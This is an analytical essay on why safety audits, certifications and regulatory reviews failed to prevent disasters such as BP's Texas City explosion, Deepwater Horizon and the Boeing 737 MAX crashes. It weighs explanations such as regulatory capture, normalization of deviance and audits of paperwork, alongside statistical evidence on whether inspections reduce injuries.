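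In July 2004 the refinery's managers told BP's refining chief that they would rely on workers and procedures where possible rather than buy new equipment. They acknowledged that this would save capital but leave a "shrinking margin for human error." The strategy therefore favored corrective actions that a company can complete with a new rule or a training course.

### What the workers told Telos

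Late in 2004, after three deaths at the refinery that year, its top manager hired the Telos Group, a consultancy, to find out what employees thought about safety. Telos surveyed 1,080 of them and interviewed 112. In January 2005 it reported "an exceptional degree of fear of catastrophic incidents". Workers thought managers worried too much about seat belts and too little about explosions. They also described checking boxes on safety forms as a formality.

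Telos suggested that managers neglected equipment because injuries counted for or against whoever was in charge at the time, while the consequences of skipping maintenance might come later, "on someone else's watch." Managers at Texas City changed unusually often, which would have strengthened the incentive to put off maintenance.

The refinery's manager accepted the report. He had argued against a 25 percent budget cut for 2005, and BP's refining executives agreed to restore less than half of the money. In February two of those executives heard a presentation on the Telos findings, the budget and the overdue safety work.

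The warning of deaths within 12 to 18 months came from the refinery's 2005 business plan. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board dates the plan to March 15, eight days before the explosion, though Gyenes placed the warning a few months before the explosion. On March 17 the refinery's manager told supervisors that safety performance so far that year "may be the best ever", referring to injuries. BP's executives had considered intervening further at Texas City, but decided not to because its injury rate had improved.

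Before the restart, managers at BP's refinery knew that the tower's level gauge, a backup sight glass and a pressure valve were malfunctioning, but the refinery started the unit anyway. In more than three-quarters of the unit's startups over the previous five years, the liquid had risen above the range the gauge could measure. BP could fairly say that nobody had told its executives which unit would explode. The refinery had 30 process units, and neither the 2001 nor the 2004 process safety audit reported a fault specific to the one that did.

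### The Baker Panel

In August 2005 the Chemical Safety Board urged BP to commission an independent review of its safety management. Former Secretary of State James Baker chaired the 11-member panel, which included Nancy Leveson, a critic of safety cases. Although BP paid for the review, the BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007) found serious process safety problems at all five of the company's US refineries. A prominent panel reporting to the public after a disaster has much less reason to please its client than an auditor who hopes to be hired again next year.

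The panel concluded that BP's audits focused on legal compliance and on "verifying that required management systems were in place", as Allford quotes it. BP did not appear to use audits to check whether those systems worked or to compare a refinery with the best in the industry. Izundu reported in Oil & Gas Journal that the panel also found BP had mistaken falling injury rates for evidence of acceptable process safety. British regulators found that auditors at Buncefield, a fuel depot that burned later in 2005, had likewise checked whether systems existed, but not whether anyone used them or whether they worked.

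This criticism fits the process safety audits of 2001 and 2004. The auditors came from other BP sites, had a week to cover the whole refinery, and looked mainly at management systems instead of what workers did. The criticism does not explain why BP left so much undone after the 2002 study, the 2003 company audit and the Telos survey, which described the refinery's actual condition. Better auditing might have uncovered the danger of this tower, but the refinery's managers would still have written the corrective action plan, and BP's executives would still have set the budget. BP's 2009 audit of the Deepwater Horizon had the same limitation.

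### How a finding closes without a repair

An auditor's finding stays open until someone records that the corrective action is complete. Companies often track the share of actions they have closed, because it is easy to calculate and compare between sites. The target at the Texas City refinery was 90 percent.

Suppose an audit produces 20 findings. Eighteen concern paperwork, such as a missing signature or an outdated form, and take a few hours each to correct. The other two require a flare and new instruments, which cost millions of dollars and a long shutdown. A manager who corrects only the paperwork closes 90 percent of the findings without fixing either serious hazard. Someone who sees only the percentage may conclude that the site is nearly safe.

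The Chemical Safety Board had closed 25 of its 26 Texas City recommendations by 2025, according to AIHA's *On 20th Anniversary of Fatal Refinery Disaster, CSB Reflects on Lessons Learned* (2025). That is a good record of getting others to respond, but it does not measure how much safer refineries became.

A count is even less reliable if nobody checks the work. At Texas City, maintenance staff could close a job order without doing the work, and the computer system did not require anyone to check that it was done.

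Closing an item in a safety review can hide a hazard, as it did with the refinery's tower. Staff concluded that the tower was not at credible risk of overflowing because it had a level gauge and an alarm. But the refinery did not list these instruments as critical, so they did not get the maintenance that the conclusion depended on. The Board found no record of work on the gauge in the five years before the explosion.

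The closure rate is harder to interpret. At Texas City it fell from 95 percent in 2002 to 79 percent in 2004, and the refinery's process safety manager linked the fall to a 2003 decision to stop counting closure toward bonuses. The rate doesn't show whether staff had made more repairs while closure counted toward bonuses or had closed more findings on paper without fixing them.

BP's Texas City refinery had completed only 33 percent of the actions from its process safety investigations by the end of 2004. BP's executives learned of the poor closure rate the following February, so it was not what reassured them. The low injury rate mattered more in their decision not to intervene. The case is therefore stronger evidence that companies leave expensive findings open than that a high closure rate gives them false confidence.

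Fear of regulators can also make findings easier to close. ISHN's *What if OSHA asks for your audits* describes a survey from around 1999 in which one American company said it wrote audit findings in "very ambiguous, benign terms" and another said it destroyed them once it had a corrective action plan. A manager can close a vague finding with almost any action, and nobody can check a repair against a finding that has been destroyed. Two anonymous replies do not show how common these practices were, but they do illustrate a drawback of letting regulators use a company's own audits against it.

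Incentives can also lead managers to seek audits. Allford noticed that newly appointed site managers increasingly asked for one, possibly as a baseline for judging their own performance. A new manager can blame problems on a predecessor and take credit for fixing them, but has more to lose from a bad report after a few years in the job.

### What researchers say audits change

Hutchinson and colleagues listed an inadequate response to known, worsening problems as one kind of audit failure, and Texas City is a clear example. *Audit masquerade*, another paper by the same researchers, says in its subtitle that audits provide "comfort rather than treatment for serious safety problems." Hutchinson, who worked in safety, told the podcast The Safety of Work that audits involve "a lot of vested power and conflicting interests."

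Blewett and O'Keeffe made a related criticism in *Weighing the pig never made it heavier* (2011), a paper on safety audits in Australia. Allford summarizes several weaknesses they identified, and the cases above provide examples:

- Paperwork for its own sake: at Texas City, staff marked an outdated startup procedure as current.
- Scoring: the Peanut Corporation's misleading 91 out of 100.
- Lack of independence: TÜV SÜD's certification of the Brumadinho dam for Vale.
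- Lack of competence: AIB's audit of the peanut plant by a specialist in fresh produce.

Allford adds that scores cause particular trouble when managers' rewards depend on them, because people then argue about the number instead of the fault.

One way to test whether audits make organizations safer or only reassure people is to separate corrective actions that reduce a danger, such as moving a trailer away from a drum of flammable liquid, from those that only change a document, such as rewriting a policy. If nearly all the actions in a large sample changed only documents, that would support the critics.

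Findings about paperwork are hard to separate from findings about hazards, because a document sometimes controls the hazard. The tower's level gauge gave a false reading because its calibration did not match the density of the liquid. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board thought the likely cause was an outdated data sheet. If someone had corrected one number on that sheet and recalibrated the gauge to match, the operators might have seen that the tower was filling. A researcher who classified the correction as paperwork would have missed one of the easiest ways to prevent the disaster.

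The alarm on the drum below the stack is another example. Technicians had no written procedure for testing it, so they often pushed its float up with a rod. This set off the alarm but could not reveal that the float was damaged. A written test method might have exposed the damage. A working alarm would not have stopped the release, but the Board thought it might have given some people time to leave.

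The 2004 auditors likewise reported that many relief valves had no calculations showing whether they were the right size, a gap the refinery had known about for around 10 years. Without the calculations, nobody could be confident that the valves and the equipment behind them could handle an emergency.

Sorting actions by what they change can also lead to the opposite error, overrating a physical change. In 1997, Amoco installed an expensive new drum and stack that left the hazard in place.

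A study that counted document changes as useless would therefore exaggerate how often audits fail, while one that counted every physical change as an improvement would understate it. It would be more accurate to ask whether each action changed how equipment worked or what people did. Answering that requires knowledge of the site, and two researchers might reasonably disagree. They would also need more than the audit file, because a corrected data sheet looks the same there whether or not a technician used it to recalibrate the gauge.

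## Why reviewers accepted the paperwork

Auditors at Texas City reported much of what was wrong, but in most of the other cases the reviewers, some of them experts, gave their approval. Before workers found the hole in the reactor lid at Davis-Besse, industry peers from the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations had given the plant their top rating. *Is It Time, in the Process Industry, to Question the Limits of Audits?* (Le Coze and Dupré, 2012) suggests three possible reasons. The peers may have run out of time or not seen the lid as critical, they may have lacked the knowledge to challenge the plant's staff, or their idea of safety may have left out this kind of decline. The paper also quotes the sociologist Charles Perrow, who thought the NRC already had the information and chose to ignore it.

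People often give more than one explanation for why reviewers accepted the paperwork. *The 737 MAX disaster as an organizational failure* (2019), a blog post, lists both the FAA's lack of expertise and Boeing's influence over regulators. Both may be true, but hiring more engineers would do little to reduce Boeing's influence.

One way to distinguish incompetence from company influence is to check which way reviewers err. Incompetent reviewers should sometimes fail safe companies, while reviewers under a company's influence should err in its favor. Disaster inquiries cannot provide this test because they don't examine safe companies that reviewers wrongly failed. The Gujarat experiment came closer. The same audit firms reported more honestly when factories no longer chose and paid them, so incompetence was not the main problem there.

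### Capture

Regulatory capture means that an industry has come to steer the agency that regulates it. After the Deepwater Horizon blowout, a Wall Street Journal columnist called the Minerals Management Service a "rubber stamp" for BP. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, think that observers make this charge too easily. They would require evidence of three things:

- what the public interest required, stated so that others could prove the claim wrong;
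- that policy moved away from the public interest and toward the industry's;
- that the industry intended this and did enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the change.

Showing that a company benefited or had a motive is not enough to prove wrongdoing. Similarly, a son who argued with his father days before the father was murdered is a reasonable suspect, but the argument does not prove his guilt.

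Carrigan (2014) writes in *Captured by Disaster* that the Minerals Management Service seems at first glance to be perhaps the clearest case of capture by industry in recent history. The evidence included bribery, excessive gifts, and drug use and sexual misconduct involving agency employees and people from the industry. But most observers asked why the agency had been captured, and gave less thought to the extent of the capture or whether it explained the spill.

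After the explosion, inspectors had every reason to be strict but found almost nothing wrong on other rigs, which suggests that corrupt inspectors were not the main problem. Regulatory capture could still explain why the rules for blowout preventers were so undemanding. Carpenter and Moss call it "corrosive" capture when companies weaken regulation, to distinguish it from the older idea that established firms use regulation to keep out competitors. Proving that this happened would require evidence that companies had worked to block stricter tests.

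The agency also had its own reasons to favor drilling. According to The Regulatory Review's *Regulatory Failure and the Gulf Oil Disaster* (2011), it collected oil and gas revenue from the companies it regulated, and the government decided to split it up a month after the spill. *Why Agencies Fail*, a blog post, argues that when the agency sped up permits, it was doing what members of Congress from the Gulf region expected.

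The evidence of intent is stronger for Boeing, which admitted concealing changes to MCAS from the FAA group that assessed pilot training. But deceiving officials is different from capturing them, since the officials might have objected if they had known the truth. The better evidence of capture is that FAA managers overruled their own experts and sided with Boeing.

Defenders of the FAA's system reply that manufacturers want safe aircraft too. *Watching the Watchmaker* (Downer, 2009) gives the example of the DC-10 airliner, which had several notorious accidents in the 1970s and 1980s. Airlines canceled their options to buy it, and its manufacturer eventually had to merge with Boeing. But Downer acknowledges that a company competing to sell a new model may still accept more risk than the public would.

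Carpenter and Moss's test for capture is very strict. *What Is Regulatory Capture?*, a review of their book in The New Rambler, notes that perhaps no case passes it without controversy. An agency can therefore be under strong industry influence even if nobody can prove capture by this standard. Capture also comes in degrees. In a later chapter of the book, Moss and Carpenter suspect that most regulators are subject to some undue influence, but that it seldom makes regulation worse than no regulation.

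### Too few people, too little knowledge

A reviewer without the time or training to judge evidence may accept it. If so, reviewers should struggle most with new technology, and better-trained reviewers should catch more faults.

The FAA's history fits the first prediction. Between 1980 and 1992, according to Downer, the number of company engineers acting for the agency's two main certification branches rose by 330 percent, while the agency's own certification staff grew by 31 percent. When the FAA certified the Boeing 747-400, it delegated an estimated 75 to 95 percent of the test plans for advanced computer systems, which, like MCAS, depended on software, and a smaller share in familiar fields such as aircraft structures.

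Lack of knowledge also explains why an inspector at Davis-Besse was not alarmed by rust on the lid, and why an auditor who specialized in fresh produce did not ask about salmonella in peanuts. It is a poor explanation for Brumadinho, where TÜV SÜD's staff understood liquefaction well enough to expect the dam to fail its test.

Ignorance alone does not explain approval, either. A reviewer who cannot understand the evidence could just as well refuse to sign.

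### Who has to prove what

When a reviewer is unsure whether a plant is safe, the decision depends on who has the burden of proof. The plant keeps running if the reviewer must show that it is dangerous, but stops if the company must show that it is safe.

Suppose that 10 of 100 plants have a serious fault, but that the evidence is conclusive at only one in five plants, whether faulty or sound. Reviewers could then prove that 2 of the faulty plants are dangerous, and companies could prove that 18 of the 90 sound plants are safe. If reviewers must prove danger to close a plant, 98 plants keep running, including 8 faulty ones. If companies must prove safety to keep a plant open, only 18 plants keep running, and 72 sound plants close along with the 10 faulty ones. Regulators hesitate to demand full proof of safety partly because it would close so many sound plants.

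The example also shows that honest ignorance can produce errors that all favor the company, just as regulatory capture would. So one could not identify capture even from a complete record of a regulator's mistakes without also knowing who had to prove what.

At Davis-Besse, the NRC believed it could not order a shutdown over a leak it had not proved. Boeing had to show that the 737 MAX complied with the rules, but it did not have to justify its assumption that pilots would recognize a failure within one second.

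The Nimrod safety case was supposed to show that the aircraft was safe, so the burden of proof does not explain why reviewers accepted it. The Ministry of Defence signed it off without reading it carefully, and the requirement to prove safety therefore gave little protection.

### Growing used to a warning

On January 28, 1986, the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people aboard. The rubber O-rings sealing a joint in a booster rocket had failed, letting hot gas escape. Engineers had found damaged O-rings after earlier flights. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan argued that the engineers had mostly followed NASA's rules. They analyzed the damage, judged the risk acceptable and recorded their reasons, which made similar damage on later flights seem normal. Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance.

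The burden of proof mattered too. On the night before the Challenger launch, engineers at the company that made the boosters warned that cold weather could stop the O-rings from sealing, but their data were inconclusive. One of the engineers, Roger Boisjoly, later testified that they had been expected to prove that launching was unsafe.

If normalization explains an approval, the records should show people openly accepting a problem and gradually relaxing their standards. Newcomers should also find the same evidence more alarming than insiders do. The first sign is clear at Davis-Besse, where cleaning boric acid off the air coolers became routine. Normalization does not explain the approval of MCAS, which was too new for anyone to have grown used to its faults. It also does not explain the auditor's approval of the peanut plant, because the visit lasted less than a day.

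Investigators can also find normalization too easily after a disaster. Le Coze and Dupré repeat a colleague's remark that "most organisations operate in a degraded mode most of the time". If so, many plants that never have a major accident also tolerate problems, so investigators need to show that the tolerance they found was unusual.

### Checking what leaves a record

Michael Power, a professor of accounting at the London School of Economics (LSE), argued in *The Audit Society* (1997) that audits test more whether controls can be audited than whether they work. Auditors usually cannot observe safety directly, so they ask for records. Organizations respond by adopting measures that make them "auditable", according to an LSE summary of Power's research. Auditors then examine this system of controls rather than its results.

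If Power is right, good records should often accompany bad equipment. In an extreme example, the North Sea construction project had complete quality records for a fire detection system that nobody had installed. *Examining the asymptote in safety progress* (Dekker and Pitzer, 2015) uses the term "fantasy documents" for audits, safety cases and calculations that make a changing operation look more stable than it is. It also cites a study of Finnish construction and manufacturing between 1977 and 1991, in which lower rates of reported incidents went with higher death rates (a correlation of −0.82). Companies may have been hiding incidents, but the same pattern would appear if reporting improved over those years while work became safer.

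Power's theory fits Piper Alpha less well. Many of the platform's permits were visibly incomplete, so an inspector who cared only about records should have noticed the problem.

Le Coze and Dupré found support for Power's argument in their fieldwork, mainly in the chemical industry. At one company, teams of two or three auditors spent two or three days at a site, checking the parts of its safety management system separately. At a site where the researchers spent several days, the auditors had missed the arrival of a new director, the replacement of an experienced safety manager, changes in contracting and training, and pressure to adapt procedures to keep up production. These changes affected one another, but the auditors' method did not connect them.

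The researchers think audits suit complex organizations badly because comparing records with procedures covers little of what safety depends on. Nobody can write a procedure for every situation, so safety depends partly on how people adapt. It also depends on the equipment, the displays that operators use, conflicts between staff, and commercial pressure.

Many of the people Le Coze and Dupré interviewed preferred audits by someone who did the same job at another site. At Texas City, however, BP had used auditors from its other sites, and they also concentrated on management systems. Le Coze and Dupré do not show that longer fieldwork like their own predicts accidents better than audits do.

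Power has accepted some criticism of the theory. In *The audit society - second thoughts*, Power (2000) conceded that many of its claims needed more evidence. In *Twenty-five years of the audit society*, Power (2024) lists three objections: the theory relied too heavily on Britain, tended to select cases by their outcome, and did not explain what kept the process going. In *Modelling the microfoundations of the audit society*, Power (2021) had proposed an answer to the last objection: producing an audit trail disposes people to keep producing one. Power added that auditing does not necessarily undermine an organization's values and may support them.

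Some researchers view audits more favorably. According to Le Coze and Dupré, a 1990s study by Chaplin and Hale of a safety rating system at a petrochemical company was fairly positive. Chaplin and Hale thought the system suited bureaucratic organizations but would work less well in small ones or those that constantly had to improvise.

### Judging people instead of machines

Downer argues that the FAA could not judge a modern airliner for itself even with unlimited resources. To test whether an engine can survive a collision with birds, for example, engineers fire dead birds into it from a cannon at 200 knots. Critics point out that aircraft are allowed to fly at 250 knots at low altitude. The FAA replies that a faster bird would put less stress on the blades, but the pilots' union doubts that anyone has proved this. Judging such questions takes close experience with the engine, which the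 manufacturer's engineers have and FAA officials usually lack.

The FAA judges which engineers are competent and honest, and relies on them to judge the aircraft. Downer calls this "second-order" regulation. If trusted engineers leave or come under pressure, it can fail without any visible change in the documents.

The 737 MAX partly fits this account. The FAA relied on Boeing's engineers, and when it interviewed them, it found that they were under undue pressure. But an outsider could have understood the main flaw in MCAS, because any competent engineer who knew that it relied on one sensor could have asked what would happen if that sensor failed. Downer's *What Boeing's Door-Plug Debacle Says About the Future of Aviation Safety* also attributes the crashes to avoidable design faults.

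The safety of flying is an obvious objection to both Power and Downer. *Boeing 737 MAX* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2024) cites less than one fatal accident per 45 million US flights as evidence that the review process is reliable. If reviewers rely on trust and paperwork, that seems to work well in aviation.

*The Aviation Paradox* (Downer, 2017) accepts that airliners are very safe but doubts that tests and calculations can explain why. The FAA requires critical systems to run for an average of more than a billion hours between failures. Testing one system for that long would take about 114,000 years, so engineers test the parts and calculate the rest. These calculations are reliable only if a part and its backup fail independently, but a flock of birds can disable two engines at once.

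Downer thinks the predictions are accurate because manufacturers change their designs slowly and learn from accidents. After two Comet airliners crashed in 1953 and 1954, for example, investigators found that the corners of their rectangular windows caused cracks, and later airliners had windows with rounded corners. Regulators can therefore expect a new model to be about as safe as earlier ones. Concorde, which had a radically different design, had one fatal crash in about 50,000 flights, a much worse record than other airliners, although a single crash is weak evidence of the true rate. Downer argues that nuclear regulators cannot rely on experience this way because reactors are too few and too varied.

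This answers much of the objection, but it probably undervalues reviewers' work. Airlines and manufacturers need accurate records to learn from accidents, and regulators can make them apply the lessons. Downer's argument also suggests that an old design's safety record is least useful for judging its new parts, such as MCAS on the 737.

### Comparing the explanations

No single explanation fits every case, and several fit Davis-Besse.

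| Explanation | Fits well | Fits badly | Evidence that would separate it from the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capture | FAA managers who sided with Boeing | Davis-Besse inspectors who did not recognize the danger | Officials understood the danger but gave way to deliberate industry pressure |
| Lack of staff or expertise | Davis-Besse; the peanut plant | Brumadinho | Better-trained reviewers find the fault under the same rules |
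| Burden of proof | The delayed shutdown at Davis-Besse | Nimrod | The same evidence leads to a different decision when the company must prove safety |
| Normalization of deviance | Challenger; the coolers at Davis-Besse | MCAS; the peanut plant | Newcomers find the same evidence more alarming than insiders do |
| Auditing what leaves a record | Texas City's process safety audits | Piper Alpha's incomplete permits | Ratings follow the quality of the records, even when the equipment is equally good |
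| Judging people instead of machines | Much of the 737 MAX's certification | The peanut plant | Identical documents get different results depending on who signed them |

Lack of expertise and the burden of proof together explain more than either does alone, and neither explanation requires bad faith. Hiring experts helps less if they can act only on conclusive proof. Companies could instead be required to prove safety, but that helps little if nobody can judge the proof. Neither remedy would have been enough at Brumadinho, where prosecutors say the certifier understood the danger but risked losing the contract by reporting it.

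## How much a passed audit tells you

The cases so far all became known because of failures. Nobody holds a public inquiry into a refinery that passed its audit and then ran for 20 years without an accident. These cases therefore cannot show that approval is worthless, because they leave out approved organizations that had no disaster.

Large organizations that have never passed a review are also probably rare. Nine private food audit firms alone carry out more than 200,000 audits and inspections a year, according to Doering, writing for the law firm Gowling WLG. Lim, Zheng and Ollinger (2026) report in *Signaling Food Safety* that more than half of US poultry plants hold a certificate under one of the main private food safety standards. Most plants that make people ill will have passed an audit or inspection if most plants overall have.

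### A thousand sites, ten of them faulty

Suppose that 10 of 1,000 sites have a serious hidden fault. An audit catches half of these but also wrongly fails 10 percent of the 990 sound sites. It passes 891 sound sites and the other 5 faulty ones. The risk that an approved site is faulty is therefore 5 in 896, or about 0.56 percent, down from 1 percent before the audit.

Now suppose the audit catches only one faulty site in ten. It then fails faulty and sound sites at the same rate, so a site that passes is as likely to be faulty as it was before the audit, even though the auditors visited every site and failed 100 of them.

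| | Audit catches half of the faulty sites | Audit catches a tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty sites that pass | 5 | 9 |
| Sound sites that pass | 891 | 891 |
| Risk of a grave fault at a site that passed | 0.56% | 1% |
| Risk of a grave fault at a site that failed | 4.8% | 1% |

A disaster at a site that passed its audit does not prove the audit was useless, though people often treat it as proof. Suppose a group of sites has nine faults, and each will eventually cause a disaster unless an audit catches it and the owner repairs it. An audit that catches four faults leaves five disasters, and one that catches none leaves nine. In both cases, every disaster happens at a site that passed, so studying one disaster at a time cannot reveal the four that the better audit prevented.

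A clean record is slightly more informative if owners ignore what auditors find, as BP often did at Texas City. A faulty site would then hold a pass half the time under the better audit and nine times in ten under the useless one, so one clean record would favor the useless audit as the explanation by less than two to one. Even this assumes that the disaster was chosen without looking at its audits, and many famous cases are famous partly because the organization had passed.

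Knowing the outcome also affects how investigators see a site. If a team searched an ordinary food plant as thoroughly as federal inspectors searched Blakely after the outbreak, it would find faults there too. The earlier auditor deserves blame mainly for missing faults that were worse than usual. The untested roaster was probably one of those, but the mold in the cooler may not have been.

### A measured miss rate

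How often auditors miss problems is usually unknown because nobody rechecks the sites that passed. American hospitals are an exception. Medicare, the federal health insurance program for older people, generally accepts hospitals accredited by the Joint Commission, a private nonprofit, and state inspectors have rechecked a sample of these hospitals.

GAO's *Medicare* (2004) examined 500 hospitals accredited by the Joint Commission. State inspectors found serious deficiencies, such as inadequate nursing or fire safety, at 157 of them. The Joint Commission had missed serious deficiencies at 123 of those 157, or 78 percent. Medicare officials had tried to count only deficiencies that probably existed when the Joint Commission visited.

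The Joint Commission therefore caught 22 percent of the deficient hospitals. If it wrongly flagged none of the other 343, its approval lowered the chance of a serious deficiency from 31 percent to 26 percent. If it wrongly flagged 22 percent of them, its approval left the chance at 31 percent. The Joint Commission objected that GAO had given it too little credit for problems that hospitals corrected before the state inspectors arrived. This is a fair point, because the inspectors could not find problems that an audit had already led hospitals to fix, and counting those hospitals would raise the catch rate.

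Medicare summarizes these checks with a "disparity rate", which the Joint Commission's *Proportion of Deemed Facilities Receiving Validation Surveys* defines as the number of surveys that missed a serious deficiency divided by the number of surveys checked. The rate for the 500 hospitals was about 25 percent, and the National Center for Health Research cites a later figure of 46 percent. The rate can mislead because it also depends on how many hospitals have serious deficiencies. If only 20 of 500 hospitals had them and the accreditor missed all 20, the rate would be 4 percent.

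Medicare has since moved toward sending observers with the accreditor's team instead of repeating the survey. It resumed this approach in fiscal 2024, according to CMS's *FY 2022 Report to Congress (RTC)* (2025). Observers can notice what a surveyor overlooks, but they may also affect how the surveyor works, as GAO warned in 2004 about a Joint Commission pilot test.

### Whether inspections prevent injuries

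An inspection can make a site safer even if outsiders learn little from a pass. Researchers have studied this effect on safety more thoroughly than what a pass reveals, mostly for government inspections. If they simply compared inspected sites with others, inspections would appear to cause injuries, because regulators tend to choose dangerous sites.

In California, however, inspectors chose some workplaces in high-injury industries at random. Levine, Toffel and Johnson paired 409 of these with 409 similar workplaces that were eligible but not chosen (*Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, 2012). Relative to the others, the inspected sites' injury rates fell 9.4 percent (95 percent confidence interval, 2.1 to 17.7 percent) and their injury costs fell 26 percent (8.3 to 51.3 percent). They found no evidence that inspections reduced employment,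 sales, credit ratings or the firms' chances of survival.

The comparison was not fully random. According to a US Department of Labor review with the same title as the study, the researchers did not have the list from which the inspected sites were drawn, so they chose the comparison sites themselves, matching on industry, region and other features. Some of those sites may have been on the list but not inspected, at the inspectors' discretion. The department rated the evidence "moderate", but noted that injuries at the two groups had followed similar trends before the inspections, which makes a large bias less likely.

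The same researchers later studied a federal program that used a real lottery to choose workplaces for inspection. It covered 13,251 unusually hazardous workplaces between 2001 and 2010. According to *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections*, a summary by Arnold Ventures, the foundation that supported the work, injuries serious enough to keep someone off work fell 3 percent at the sites the lottery chose. They fell 4 percent at the sites inspectors visited, or 0.8 injuries per inspection over about four years. The result narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance (p = 0.07).

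In the published version, *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023) report a larger reduction of 2.4 serious injuries per inspection over five years, or 9 percent. The longer period may explain some of the difference. So may the way the analysis handled the 24 percent of unchosen sites that inspectors later visited anyway, since those visits made the two groups more alike. An inspection cost the government about $3,400, so the government paid between $1,400 and $4,300 for each serious injury prevented. The researchers also estimated that better targeting could have prevented up to twice as many serious injuries.

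The federal program targeted workplaces whose injury rate exceeded a cutoff. In *The Effect of Workplace Inspections on Worker Safety*, Li and Singleton (2017) compared workplaces just above the cutoff with those just below it. The two groups should be nearly alike, except that inspectors visited more of the workplaces above the cutoff. They estimated that an inspection prevented about 1.6 cases of lost or restricted work per 100 full-time workers.

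Other studies found little or no effect from inspections. *The impact of regulatory workplace safety inspections on workers' compensation claim rates* (McLeod, Macpherson and colleagues, 2024) compared inspected firms in Alberta with similar uninspected ones. Inspections had no effect in manufacturing. Claims fell 28 percent at transport firms in the second year after repeated inspections, but rose 12 percent at construction firms in the first year. Perhaps inspections led construction workers to report more injuries, though that would not explain why workers elsewhere did not do the same.

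A randomized trial in Norway also found no significant effect. Garshol, Knardahl and colleagues (2024) assigned home-care services in 96 municipalities to inspections, workshops or neither, and measured employees' health and sick leave. Their study, *Effects of the Labor Inspection Authority’s regulatory tools on physician-certified sick leave*, is weak evidence that inspections fail. Only 42 percent of employees responded at the start, most of those later dropped out, and the pandemic began during the follow-up. The services also had three weeks' notice, and inspectors visited their offices but not the homes where employees lifted patients.

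*Building Safer Sites* (2025), a study of construction data, found that incidents were 17.3 percent less likely after inspections prompted by complaints than after other inspections. The researchers matched the two groups on firm size, industry, region and past violations. But workers often complain when a site is at its worst, and some of those sites would have improved anyway.

The most recent review of this research, *Scoping review on the effect of labour inspections on occupational health* by Schubert, Bolm-Audorff and colleagues (2026), combined 12 studies and found a 25 percent lower risk of injury at inspected workplaces. The results varied so much between studies that this average means little. The two newest studies showed an 11 percent reduction. Together with the Californian and federal results, this suggests that a typical inspection prevents at most about a tenth of injuries,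 and that some prevent none.

These findings may not apply to private audits. Schubert and colleagues report that inspections worked better when they led to orders or large penalties, which a private auditor cannot impose. More honest private audits did reduce pollution in Gujarat, but a regulator there could act on their results.

### Why this does not settle the question of disasters

Researchers study injuries rather than disasters because there are enough injuries to count. Suppose that each of the 13,251 workplaces in the federal study had a 1 in 10,000 chance of a disaster each year, and that inspections halved that chance. If the researchers had split the sites evenly into inspected and uninspected groups and followed them for five years, they could expect about 1.7 disasters in the inspected group and 3.3 in the uninspected group. There would be about a 30 percent chance that the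 inspected sites had at least as many disasters as the others. Even a study this large could therefore easily miss the fact that inspections had halved the risk of disaster.

Many of the workplaces were nursing homes and warehouses, where nothing like a blowout can happen. Injury rates cannot be used to judge the risk of such a disaster, as Deepwater Horizon shows.

Mendeloff and Gray (2005) found that inspections also reduced injuries that the cited rules didn't cover, which suggested that managers had started paying more attention to safety in general. If that attention extends to level gauges and pressure tests, inspections may prevent some disasters too. At Texas City, though, workers thought their managers were focusing on seat belts instead.

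### Whether scores predict outbreaks

Restaurants offer a better test of prediction, because inspectors score them often and outbreaks are more common than explosions. Jones and colleagues (2004), in *Restaurant Inspection Scores and Foodborne Disease*, analyzed 167,574 inspections in Tennessee. Forty-nine restaurants that later caused outbreaks had scored an average of 81.2 out of 100 at their last routine inspection, compared with 82.2 for all inspections.

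The scores depended heavily on the inspector. One inspector's average was 69 and another's was 92, and differences between restaurants can't explain most of that gap. More than 9,000 inspections with scores above 90 included at least one of the violations most likely to make people ill, and none of those violations was among the 12 most common. Scores like these mostly measure dirty floors and the inspector's strictness, so it is unsurprising that they don't predict outbreaks.

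Particular violations may be more useful than the total. The Tennessee restaurants with outbreaks had more often been cited for poor handwashing and hygiene, although there were only 49 of them. A 2026 review by researchers in Minnesota and Helsinki also found that restaurants with outbreaks more often had a history of hygiene violations (McDill, 2026, *Restaurant inspection data could help prevent foodborne illness and outbreaks*). But the studies in the review did not all agree (Henderson, 2026, *Better Use of Restaurant Inspection Data Could Help Prevent Foodborne Illness Outbreaks*).

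Food Safety News' *Study assesses link between inspection results and outbreaks* (2022) reported that restaurants in Finland that went on to have outbreaks had done better on hand hygiene than others. Inspection results were more informative for institutional kitchens, since the ones that had outbreaks had been dirtier and worse maintained. The median gap between inspection and outbreak was more than seven months, long enough for a kitchen to fix its faults or develop new ones.

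The evidence on certificates is similarly mixed. Lim and colleagues compared laboratory tests from 592 US poultry plants and found less salmonella on products from certified plants, but not consistently less *Campylobacter*, another common cause of food poisoning. Careful plants may be more likely to seek certification, so the certificate may not have caused the difference. That matters much more to a regulator deciding whether to require certificates than to a supermarket that only wants to know which chicken is cleaner.

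A ten-year study of US railroads found that high audit scores were associated with somewhat better legal compliance but not necessarily with better safety, according to Powell, Erdozain and colleagues (2013) in *Audits and inspections are never enough*.

### When a pass makes people relax

A pass can do harm if people drop other precautions because of it. Powell and colleagues argue that auditors provide a snapshot, while buyers believe they get a full check of the product and the process. Buyers also often do not read the report closely. Food Engineering's *In many recent foodborne illness outbreaks/recalls, processors passed audits with high marks* warns that some food companies may make the same mistake about their own plants, as workers at Blakely seem to have done.

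The evidence for this is mostly anecdotal. The Californian and federal studies provide an indirect check, because any relaxation at an inspected workplace would have raised its later injuries and reduced the measured benefit. On average, any relaxation was too small to cancel the benefit. But the studies did not separately analyze workplaces that passed, and they could not show whether customers stopped checking their suppliers.

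The harm from that can outweigh the benefit of the audit. Suppose a buyer tests the products of all 1,000 sites itself and catches 6 of the 10 faulty sites, leaving 4. It then switches to the better audit, which catches 5, and stops its own tests because its remaining suppliers have all passed. Now 5 faulty sites remain, because the audit, though informative, has replaced a better check. If the buyer had kept testing, and its tests still caught 60 percent of the faulty sites that the auditors missed, only 2 would remain.

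## What was reformed and whether it worked

Governments responded to most of these disasters by changing how they review safety. Some changes targeted the fault that had just caused harm, such as a corroded reactor lid, while others were meant to find faults nobody had thought of yet. Because major accidents are so rare, showing that a new method of review has prevented a different accident is much harder than checking whether an old fault has come back. Since 2025, US agencies have loosened several of the reforms.

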